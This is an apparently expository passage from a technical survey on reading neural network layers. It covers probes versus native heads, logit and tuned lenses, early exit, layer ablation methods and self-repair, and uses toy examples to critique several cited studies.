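Masarczyk and colleagues also tested whether the tunnel's weights were specific to one task. They trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the network after each task. On the first task, the first extractor was 92.0% accurate with the first tunnel and 92.5% with the second. When Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, switching to the second tunnel reduced accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6%. They used Masarczyk and colleagues' definition of the tunnel, so layers that add little to a probe's accuracy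 can still learn a lot that is specific to the task.

### Needed by what?

These results seem contradictory only if "needed" always means the same thing. Masarczyk and colleagues' experiments on VGG-19 address four different questions:

| What might need the tunnel? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen network with its native head | Reset the tunnel's weights and change nothing else | Performance fell significantly |
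| The frozen extractor with a refitted head | Train a linear probe at layer 7 | The probe reached at least 98% of the network's accuracy |
| Any network trained for the task | Train a shorter network from scratch | Accuracy was similar on five-class tasks |
| The frozen network on unfamiliar data | Train probes to recognise classes from another dataset | Accuracy fell inside the tunnel |

How well a shorter network can learn depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues removed most of the blocks from ResNet-152 before training. On CIFAR-10 the error rose only from 8.5% to 9.2%, but on ImageNet it rose from 31.7% to 41.5%.

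A network can also be shortened partway through training. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) tracked the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between them at each layer. Once this ratio showed a stable division between earlier and later layers, they cut off the later ones, attached a new linear head and continued training. Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, this removed 35.2% to 94.2% of the parameters, with accuracy comparable to the full networks. They tested only convolutional networks and perceptrons, and the method may not carry over to transformers.

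This result shows only that the remaining layers can learn to work without the removed ones. The same is true of the result for *MedJev*, the medical model whose last layers were removed before further training.

Extra layers can also help during training even if the finished network could do without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, built networks with two ordinary layers followed by a varying number of purely linear ones. A chain of linear layers computes

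$$W_L \cdots W_4 W_3 h = W h, \qquad \text{where } W = W_L \cdots W_4 W_3,$$

so after training one could replace the whole chain with the single matrix $W$ and get exactly the same answers. Yet networks with more linear layers were more accurate on test images. The extra layers presumably led training to a better choice of $W$ and of the weights before it. A refitted head can thus replace these layers perfectly, although a network trained without them would have done worse.

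### A layer that only swaps two numbers

A small example shows how a layer can be essential to a network without making the classes any more separate. Let layer 1 produce the same two numbers as in the earlier example of a probe that reads what the network ignores,

$$h_1 = (3y + \varepsilon_a,\; y + \varepsilon_b),$$

where $y$ is the class (+1 or −1) and the other terms are noise. Layer 2 swaps the two numbers, and the native head answers with the sign of the second.

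In the full network, the head therefore reads $3y + \varepsilon_a$ and is right 99.9% of the time. If we skip layer 2, the same head reads $y + \varepsilon_b$ and is right only 84.1% of the time. If we then refit the head to read the first number, accuracy returns to 99.9%. A new network trained without layer 2 could also learn to read the first number.

The swap does not change the distance between any two hidden states, so the silhouette score is the same at both layers, and t-SNE plots of the two layers would be identical if they started from the same positions. Neither the score nor the plots could show that the network makes about 159 mistakes per 1,000 inputs without layer 2 and about one with it.

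Even so, the network gives the same answer with and without layer 2 on 84% of inputs. Early-exit methods try to use such cases by stopping sooner on some inputs than on others.

The result also depends on the data. Suppose the first number reflects the background of a photograph and the second the shape of the object. If new photographs have random backgrounds, the first number becomes pure noise:

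| Version of the network | Original data | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 99.9% | 50% |
| Layer 2 skipped, native head | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Layer 2 skipped, head refitted on the original data | 99.9% | 50% |

On the original data, layer 2 prevents most of the network's mistakes. On the new data it causes them.

### No layer can add information about the class

The swap layer moves information without adding any. The data processing inequality is the formal version of the limit mentioned earlier, that no layer can add any. Let $H_l$ be everything the network holds after layer $l$, and let $I(y; H_l)$ be the mutual information between it and the class, which is the average number of bits by which knowing $H_l$ reduces our uncertainty about $y$. If the network computes $H_{l+1}$ from $H_l$ alone, then

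$$I(y; H_{l+1}) \le I(y; H_l).$$

The two sides are equal for the swap layer, because one can undo a swap. They can differ when a layer discards information. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most of their experiments, the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel. Contracting each class towards its centre removes differences among its members, and those differences may help tell other classes apart. Linear probes don't measure mutual information, but we would expect their accuracy to decline if the tunnel discarded some of it.

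Later layers often make the classes easier to read, which is consistent with the inequality because they can do this without adding information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw numbers. The numbers contain all the information in the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to react.

The inequality also shows why a refitted head must be simple to be informative. An unrestricted head could classify the inputs from layer 1, or from the raw pixels, at least as well as from the last layer, because it could include the later layers and the native head. Some function is therefore guaranteed to classify from layer 7 of VGG-19 as accurately as the full network, but it is informative that a linear function can do so almost as accurately.

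### What later layers can still do

Later layers may need to put the answer where the native head reads it, as the swap layer does. Training sometimes fails to make this connection. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' hidden states contained a well-calibrated estimate of whether their answers were correct. But the confidence they stated in words followed a different direction, almost at right angles to that of the estimate (cosine below 0.04).

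Later layers can also widen the margin between classes. Suppose a layer replaces a number $a$, whose sign gives the class, with $\tanh(5a)$. This never changes the sign, so accuracy stays the same. But it moves 0.5 to 0.987, and a later disturbance of −0.6 would flip the sign of 0.5 but not of 0.987. Papyan and colleagues found that networks became more resistant to adversarial changes (small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes) as neural collapse progressed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that tighter clusters may be useful even after accuracy on ordinary images has stopped rising.

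A network's probabilities can matter as well as its answers. In the swap example, let $a = 3y + \varepsilon_a$. The correct probability that $y$ is +1 is $\sigma(6a)$, where $\sigma$ is the function a linear probe uses. If $a$ is 0.2, the correct probability is 77%, but a head that computes $\sigma(a)$ gives 55%. A later layer that multiplies $a$ by 6 would correct this without changing any answers, so it would seem unnecessary if judged by accuracy alone.

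There is some evidence that later layers help calibrate a language model's confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately, and the training seemed to act mainly on a late step that turns an existing signal into words. But later layers don't always improve calibration. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence estimates from hidden states were usually best calibrated between layers 16 and 24, and often worsened towards the end of the network.

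A network can also choose the wrong answer when its scores contain enough information to identify the right one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example with two classes, 0 and 1. The head always gives class 0 a score of 0. It gives class 1 a score of −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Class 0 always has the higher score, so the network is wrong whenever the correct answer is 1. But the score for class 1 still differs between the two cases, and adding 1.5 to it would correct every mistake.

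Later layers can also overwrite a class that was readable earlier. Galanti and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on handwritten digits. At a tolerance of 1%, its effective depth was 5 with correct labels and 10 when they replaced 2% of the labels with random ones. The full network learned all the training labels, including the wrong ones. On test images, the wrong labels tended to affect nearest-centre classifiers at intermediate layers less than they affected the full network. The earlier layers may have placed a mislabelled 7 among the other 7s, and the later layers may then have moved it to the class on its label. If so, a plot of an intermediate layer would show the digit in the right cluster even though the network gives the wrong answer.

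In a transformer, later layers can also bring in information from other tokens. The limit on information applies to all the tokens' hidden states together, $H_l = (h_l^{(1)}, \dots, h_l^{(T)})$. For the last token, it gives

$$I(y; h_{l+1}^{(T)}) \le I(y; H_l),$$

but it does not prevent $I(y; h_{l+1}^{(T)})$ from being larger than $I(y; h_l^{(T)})$.

Suppose the last token holds $b = y + \varepsilon_b$ and an earlier token holds $a = 3y + \varepsilon_a$. The best classifier on the last token alone is right 84.1% of the time. Attention in the next layer then adds $a$ to the last token's number, giving $4y + \varepsilon_a + \varepsilon_b$, whose sign gives the correct class 99.8% of the time. The classes were already partly separated at the last token before this layer, but no head refitted there could have matched the later accuracy.

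Ravulapalli and Chadha's own experiments use a task that depends on such a transfer. Each prompt contains several pairs of words, some distracting words, and then a question about which word was paired with a particular one from the list. The pairs are random every time, and the prompt ends with the same words whichever pair the question is about. The last token's vector therefore starts with no information about the answer, and attention has to move that information there from earlier in the prompt.

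## What does early exit establish?

Early exit means stopping a network after an intermediate layer and producing an answer from the hidden state there. With the native head, this shows whether the frozen network would give the same answers without its later layers. If the head is refitted, early exit shows what the new head can extract from that layer, which is often much more than the native head can.

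### Three ways to read an intermediate layer

All the hidden states in a transformer's residual stream have the same size, so the native head can read any of them. Researchers call this the logit lens, because "logit" is another word for the scores that the head produces. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what it leaves out. The full network computes

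$$\text{scores} = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + \Delta_{l+1} + \dots + \Delta_L),$$

where Norm (the final normalisation) and $W$ are the two steps of the native head. The logit lens computes

$$\text{scores}_l = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l),$$

which sets the output of every later layer to zero. As *LayerSkip* (2024) points out, this is equivalent to skipping all the remaining layers. For a one-token answer, the logit lens at layer 18 gives exactly what the network would output if it ended there.

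Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a learned affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$\text{scores}_l = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

The network and its native head stay frozen. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the probabilities at layer $l$ as close as possible to the network's final probabilities. A fully refitted head also replaces $W$ and can contain extra layers.

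Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on the network's own outputs, so it learns to reproduce the network's mistakes. Most probes learn from the correct answers instead, and can end up more accurate than the network.

### What the native head misses

Suppose a hidden state contains the number $y - 2$, where the class $y$ is +1 or −1. The later layers always add 2, and the native head outputs the sign of the result, so the full network is always right. At the intermediate layer, the number is −1 or −3, so the native head always outputs −1 and is right half the time. But the class was already perfectly readable there, and the later layers added nothing that depended on the input. The constant $b_l$ in a tuned lens can correct this shift, and the matrix $A_l$ can correct a change of format, such as the swapped numbers in the earlier example.

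The logit lens has similar problems in real networks. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 on a passage where the tuned lens did. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues also compared the average probability the logit lens gave each token at intermediate layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B with the average in the model's final output. These averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

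A linear probe therefore tends to recover answers at earlier layers than early exit does. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports this for analogy questions in Gemma-2-9B. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports it for a model of tabular data, where a probe could decode the answer at layer 5 and the model's own output head could decode it at about layer 8.

The top-ranked token can also be a poor guide to what a hidden state does. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts described earlier. At layer 20, the native head ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the token "Tower", but patching in that hidden state still changed the model's answer to "Paris".

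### What a strong head can add

A more powerful head can make the opposite error by computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether a country's capital could be read from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. A perceptron scored 0.396 at layer 2 of 32, while the native head scored 0.056 and could not read the capital even at the last layer. The paper concludes that the residual stream contains the capital from the earliest layers.

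The perceptron may instead have learned a general rule for getting from a country's vector to its capital's, since the hidden state at layer 2 presumably identifies the country. It beat a control for memorising by 0.27, so it was not simply memorising, but that control does not rule out a learned rule. The native head also failed at the last layer, which suggests that the model itself rarely named the capital in this test.

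The same ambiguity affects the "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a perceptron's accuracy minus the native head's at the same layer. The paper treats the gap as information that is present but not aligned with the output, but some of the gap could come from the perceptron's own computation.

An affine map can do much less computation of its own. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the network. They found the directions that mattered most to the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased them one at a time from the running model. The effects on the lens and on the model's output were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.89). This is good evidence that the lens uses information the model also uses, although erasing some directions that hardly affected the lens still changed the model's output somewhat.

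### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the native head to look for the depth at which language models settle on an answer. They gave four models 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, with four options per question. At every layer, they ranked the scores for the letters A, B, C and D. They then took the option that the full network eventually chose and averaged its rank over the 100 questions. The hard decision layer is where this average, $\bar r_l$, falls most:

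$$l^* = \arg\max_l\,(\bar r_{l-1} - \bar r_l)$$

Such a layer exists in any network whose average rank falls at all, even if it falls gradually. The evidence for an abrupt decision therefore has to come from the size of the drop and from what happens afterwards. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions:

| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank at that layer |
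|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.36 |

The paper describes the "before" and "after" accuracies inconsistently, in one place as values at single layers and in another as averages over all earlier or later layers. The average ranks are for single layers.

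Those ranks also show how often a layer's answer matched the final one. Qwen's average of 1.01 over 100 questions means the eventual answer already ranked first on 99 of them and second on the remaining one. This is strong evidence that Qwen could choose among the four letters at layer 25 without its last 11 layers, at least on these questions.

For Llama, let $n_2$, $n_3$ and $n_4$ be the numbers of questions on which the eventual answer ranked second, third and fourth at layer 18. The average rank of 1.52 gives the first equation below, and the reported standard deviation of 0.81 gives the second:

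$$n_2 + 2n_3 + 3n_4 = 52, \qquad n_2 + 4n_3 + 9n_4 = 92$$

Together they imply $n_2 + n_3 + n_4 = 32 + n_4$, with $n_4$ between 0 and 6. So on 32 to 38 of the 100 questions, Llama's top option at its "decision layer" was not its final answer. The same calculation gives 35 to 45 questions for Granite and 26 to 29 for Mistral.

Llama's accuracy is 0.80 at the final layer but 0.63 at the decision layer, which hardly supports the paper's suggestion that removing the layers after the decision layer, up to 43.75% of Llama's, would keep accuracy competitive. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised final accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, while accuracy at the decision layer went from 0.63 to 0.60, so the improvement depended on the later layers.

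The average rank can also stay level while the ranks for individual questions change. If one question's eventual answer moves from first place to second and another's moves from second to first, the average is the same. A flat line after the decision layer therefore doesn't establish that the top-ranked answer to each question has stopped changing. Qwen's average is convincing because it is so close to 1 that almost no such changes are possible at that layer.

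### No answer yet, or one the head cannot read?

Before the decision layer, accuracy was often close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. This could be because the last token has not yet received the answer, or because its hidden state already contains the answer in a form that the native head cannot decode as a letter.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment with different labels gives some support to the second explanation. They relabelled the options of another dataset, QASC, with Roman numerals. Qwen's final accuracy was slightly higher than with letters (0.77 against 0.72), but its accuracy at the decision layer was lower (0.57 against 0.70). The questions and options were the same, so the later layers probably did more to turn a choice into a label. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found such stages using activation patching as well as the native head. Models first select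 an option's symbol, then promote it, and with unusual prompts need a further step to align it with the labels in use.

The jump that Coskun and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, also gives some support to the first explanation, although their silhouette score could have missed an answer carried by a few low-variance directions. Training a linear probe on the layers before the jump would help distinguish the two explanations, because a probe can detect an answer that isn't in the native head's format.

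### One hidden state, two very different accuracies

*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A linear probe could read the answer at much earlier layers than the native head could. In a PCA plot of layer 15, the answer choices already formed partly separate clusters, but the native head's accuracy did not begin to rise until layer 21 of LLaMA-7B. Exiting at layer 15 through the native head would therefore give answers little better than guesses.

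Their own method, SimLens, uses the network's later layers to decode the hidden states. At a chosen layer, it keeps only the hidden states of the first and last tokens and runs them through the remaining layers. The last token can then no longer receive information from the question or the options. If the network still answers correctly, that token's hidden state must already have contained most of the information needed to answer.

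With LLaMA-7B on ARC, SimLens rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full network by layer 18. The gap between the two readers was large on other tasks too. Here the native head could choose any token in the vocabulary:

| LLaMA-7B | Layer | Native head | SimLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 24 | 20.4% | 70.6% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 16 | 0.0% | 84.9% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 19 | 16.9% | 43.6% |

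The native head scored 0% on yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing, so it must have been ranking other words above both "yes" and "no". *The Hard Decision Layer* would not detect this failure, because it compares only the scores of the option letters. A network that stopped at layer 25 would answer correctly only if the right letter scored higher than every other token.

SimLens still runs every later layer, so it is not a pure early exit, and its success doesn't show that those layers are unnecessary. The result suggests that between about layers 18 and 28, LLaMA-7B's later layers mainly transform information that the last token already holds. Ma and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models on these tasks. In three newer models, SimLens and the native head had almost the same best accuracy at any layer, but SimLens often reached high accuracy at an earlier layer. At layer 21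 of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it was 39.6 percentage points ahead on ARC.

Native-head exits seem to be much less useful when newer models write longer answers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a stopping rule that was given the final scores in advance. For each token, the model stopped only when a layer's scores were similar enough to the final ones. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while losing at most 5% accuracy. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama2-7B skipped 4.69% of its layers on average, Llama3-8B 0.18% and Qwen3-8B 0.10%.

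These figures are compatible with the result for Qwen3-4B at layer 25, because Wei and colleagues compared scores over the whole vocabulary and let the models write up to 1,024 tokens, so early mistakes could affect everything that followed. A different stopping rule might also skip more layers. But the contrast shows that a result about choosing one of four letters provides little evidence about early exit in general.

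### Do later layers suppress the right answer?

Sometimes the correct answer can be decoded from a network's middle layers even though its output is wrong. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked language models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models were right only about a third of the time, which is about what guessing would give. But linear probes could decode the count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers. They were less accurate at the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its answer.

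To find out what went wrong, Datta and colleagues applied the native head at each layer and subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the model's eventual wrong answer. The final layer raised this difference by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", and by about 7 points in LLaMA3.2-3B. They conclude that late layers suppress the correct answer.

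The measurements support a weaker conclusion because they cover only questions that the model got wrong. Qwen's last layer might promote "1" on every question. That would help whenever the correct count is 1, but the analysis leaves those questions out. On the questions it includes, promoting "1" would look like suppressing the right answer.

The difference between two probabilities can also grow without suppression. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.02 at a middle layer and the correct answer, "2", has 0.01, with the rest spread over other words. At the final layer, "1" has 0.60 and "2" has 0.30. The difference has risen from 0.01 to 0.30, although the correct answer has become 30 times more probable and the ratio between the two is unchanged.

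*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) offers a rival explanation for counting failures. It found that counts were linearly readable, but along directions almost unrelated to those the native head reads. The native head's accuracy at the last token peaked at 41.6%. On this account, the count never reaches the output in a usable form, so there is nothing for the last layers to suppress. Datta and colleagues have one piece of evidence for suppression that doesn't depend on applying the native head to middle layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of one last-layer attention component from a run with the correct count made the answer worse. Both explanations could be partly true.

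Belrose and colleagues found a clearer case of later layers making answers worse. They gave models several example questions with wrong answers, then a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and fell to chance by the end. Both accuracies come from the tuned lens, so a difference between a probe and the native head cannot explain the fall.

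### What to report

An early exit can be more accurate than the full network and still be a poor substitute for it. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's accuracy was 0.41 at its decision layer and 0.32 at the end. The average ranks imply that its top option changed on 31 to 40 of the 100 questions. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the early answer matches the full network's. It has to be measured separately from accuracy, because two sets of answers that are each 80% correct may match on as few as 60% of inputs.

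Agreement between an early exit and the full network also needs a baseline. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B as it judged whether reviews were positive or negative. On average, "positive" ranked first until the last layer. An early exit would therefore agree with the full network on most reviews that the full network called positive, even if the early layers had not distinguished them from negative ones. Researchers should report agreement separately for each final answer, and compare it with the agreement they would get by always giving the most common answer.

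Results for individual inputs show whether an answer has settled. *LayerSkip* describes a token for which the native head predicted "range" as early as layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". The first correct prediction is at layer 7, but the stabilization depth, after which the prediction no longer changes, is much later. The choice of head also affects stabilization depth. Belrose and colleagues compared stabilization depth with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to each question. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the native head.

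Calibration matters because most practical exit rules stop when a layer gives its answer a high enough probability. If a layer assigns 95% probability to answers that are right only 70% of the time, the rule will stop too early on many inputs. A study should therefore compare each layer's confidence with its accuracy, and each layer's probabilities with the network's final probabilities.

Finally, a study should report both a native and a refitted head at every layer, since each combination of results has a different meaning:

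| Native head | Linear refitted head | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the full network | Matches the full network | The frozen network can give these answers without its later layers |
| Fails | Matches the full network | The answer is readable, but the native head needs the later layers |
| Fails | Fails | The answer may be missing at this token, or stored in a form that a linear head cannot read |

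If only a perceptron or a larger head succeeds, the result needs a control for what that head can compute by itself. One such control is to train the same head on the network's input vectors, before the first layer. If the head does as well there, its success at layer 15 is no evidence that the first 15 layers computed the answer.

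## What does removing a layer establish?

Removing a layer, which researchers call layer ablation, shows how well the rest of the trained network works without it. If the answers stay the same, the network can give those answers without that layer. If they get worse, the layer may have computed something the network needed, or its absence may have disrupted the layers after it.

### Ways to remove a layer

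In a transformer, layer $l$ adds a vector $\Delta_l$ to the residual stream. An ablation replaces $\Delta_l$ with something else and lets the later layers run:

- *Skipping* replaces it with zero, so the next layer receives the hidden state from before the skipped layer.
- *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over many inputs.
- *Resample ablation* replaces it with the vector the same layer added in a run on another input, much as activation patching does with a hidden state.

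Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explain why skipping a layer can do damage. Layer $l+1$ normally computes its output from $h_{l-1} + \Delta_l$. Without layer $l$, it receives $h_{l-1}$ alone, an input it never received in training. They expect this mismatch to be harmful unless $\Delta_l$ is small compared with the hidden state.

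Three tiny networks show how the method affects the result. In each, the class $y$ is +1 or −1, equally often, and the native head outputs the sign of one number, or a random sign if that number is 0.

- *Offset*: this is the earlier network in which the number is $y - 2$ and the layer always adds 2.
- *Bystander*: the number is already $y$. The layer writes +1 or −1 into a second number $c$, depending on the background of the photograph. The next layer multiplies $y$ by $c^2$, which is 1 in every normal run.
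- *Carrier*: the number is 0, and the layer adds $y$.

| Ablation | Offset | Bystander | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skipping | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Resample | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Only the carrier layer supplies information about the class, but skipping the layer reduces accuracy to chance in all three networks. The bystander network fails because skipping sets $c$ to 0, a value that never occurs in normal use.

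Resampling can also make a dispensable layer look necessary. Suppose the number is already $0.5y$ before the layer, and the layer adds $y$. If we skip the layer, every answer is still right. If we replace its output with the one it gives for an input of the other class, the number becomes $0.5y - y = -0.5y$ and the answer is wrong.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared the three methods on attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Before a language model computes its scores, it divides the last hidden state by a number proportional to that state's length, so a smaller divisor scales up everything that remains after ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the small model Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that head mattered most. The divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens with zeroing, 98.75% with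 averaging and 90.66% with resampling. For another head in the last layer, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been contributing to it. They recommend avoiding zeroing where possible because it changes the hidden state's length the most.

### Layers that later layers hardly use

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers to find out which ones build on each other. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words. They ran each text through the model and recorded every layer's contribution $\Delta_l$. Then they ran the same text again with one earlier layer skipped, recorded the new contributions $\bar\Delta_l$, and computed

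$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}.$$

If a layer normally adds the vector (3, 4) and adds (3, 3) after the skip, the difference has length 1, the original has length 5, and the relative change is 0.2. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all tokens in the ten problems, in case a layer matters only rarely. This makes a finding of little influence more convincing, because a small maximum means no token showed a large change.

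Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers contributed, much more than skipping one in the second half did. But skipping a layer in the second half changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half.

They then skipped each layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Apart from a few layers at the top, the second half had almost no effect on later tokens' computations, and it affected their predictions much less than the first half did. The native head's top five tokens began to overlap with the model's final top five at about the depth where this influence faded. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token and does not compute intermediate results for later use.

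Both runs used the same text, so the experiment misses one way late layers affect what follows. When a model writes its own solution, each token it chooses becomes part of its input. If skipping a late layer makes it write "5" instead of "6", the rest of the solution builds on the 5.

A layer can have no influence on later layers and still be indispensable. Suppose that halfway through a network the right answer's score is 1.2 below its strongest rival's. Three late layers then each raise it by 0.5 relative to the rival's, whatever the other layers do, so the right answer wins by 0.3. If we skip any one of the three, the other two still add exactly what they did before, so the relative change is zero, but the right answer now loses by 0.2.

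Csordás and colleagues call it surprising, and apparently wasteful, that models use half their layers for this refinement. That may be a fair criticism of the design, but their measurements show that the trained model depends on those layers for its predictions.

The pattern is common but not universal. Csordás and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters and in two smaller Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently of one another until about layer 40, after which all the earlier computations seemed to matter. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied the method to Qwen-2.5 models and also found that they underuse their depth, but described some of its measures as unstable. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, tested 26 protein language models, which are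 trained on amino-acid sequences instead of text. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on computations at other positions in the sequence. In the ESM3 family, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly the earliest.

### Self-repair

A layer can contribute a lot even if removing it causes only a small drop, because later layers may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect was how much its output added to the top token's score when the native head read that output alone. Its total effect was how much the score changed when they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt and let all the later layers respond.

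For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later one often increased its own contribution. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. The perceptrons in late layers, which normally lowered the top token's score, also lowered it less after the removal. These responses were strongest for middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the loss. A layer that had directly added 1.0 to the score would then seem to have added only about 0.3.

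If removing a layer lowers a score by 0.3, whether that number is misleading depends on how later layers respond. Suppose the layer adds 1.0 to the score and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3, which is what the two layers together contributed in the intact network. If the later layer is instead a backup, it adds 0.7 only after the first layer is removed. The first layer was then contributing the full 1.0, and the ablation understates its contribution.

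Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. The repair was incomplete on average and very noisy. When the same head was removed, later components compensated for almost none of the lost effect on some tokens and more than all of it on others.

They attribute up to about 30% of the repair to normalisation. If $r$ is the old divisor divided by the new one, and $d$ is the head's direct effect on the correct token's score $s$, removing the head changes the score by approximately

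$$(r - 1)\,s - r\,d.$$

With $s = 10$, $d = 0.5$ and $r = 1.02$, the change is $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. A 2% change in the divisor hides more than a third of the head's contribution, even though no later layer responded differently. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but this result made them suspect that some of it is a side effect of putting a model into states that no input would produce.

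More recent work suggests that some compensation comes from what neighbouring layers do even when no layer is removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. The cosine between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer cancelled some of the previous layer's strongest directions almost completely but amplified others by about half.

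Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up and down before the next layer received it. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it completely, the next layer often added something in the missing direction instead, most clearly in early layers. They warn that complete removal creates a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the compensation may have a different cause from the everyday corrections.

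These corrections also matter for reading a layer-wise plot. If a cluster first appears right after one layer, the next layer may remove part of it.

### Removing layers together

Because of self-repair, removing layers one at a time can miss an effect that removing them together would reveal. This example uses a rule that McGrath and colleagues give as a minimal model of self-repair. The last token's hidden state starts as 0, and an earlier token holds the class $y$. Layer 1 copies $y$ to the last token. Layer 2 does the same, but only if the last token's state is still 0.

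| Removed | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Native head reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $y$ | 0 | $y$ | 100% |
| Layer 1 | – | $y$ | $y$ | 100% |
| Layer 2 | $y$ | – | $y$ | 100% |
| Both | – | – | 0 | 50% |

In the intact network, the whole answer comes from layer 1, and with both layers removed, the network can only guess. Someone who removed one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

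Simple redundancy would produce the same accuracies. If both layers always added $y$, the native head would normally receive $2y$, and either layer alone would be enough. To distinguish redundancy from self-repair, a researcher can record what layer 2 adds when layer 1 is missing, as Csordás and colleagues did for Llama. Layer 2's contribution changes from 0 to $y$ under self-repair but stays at $y$ under redundancy.

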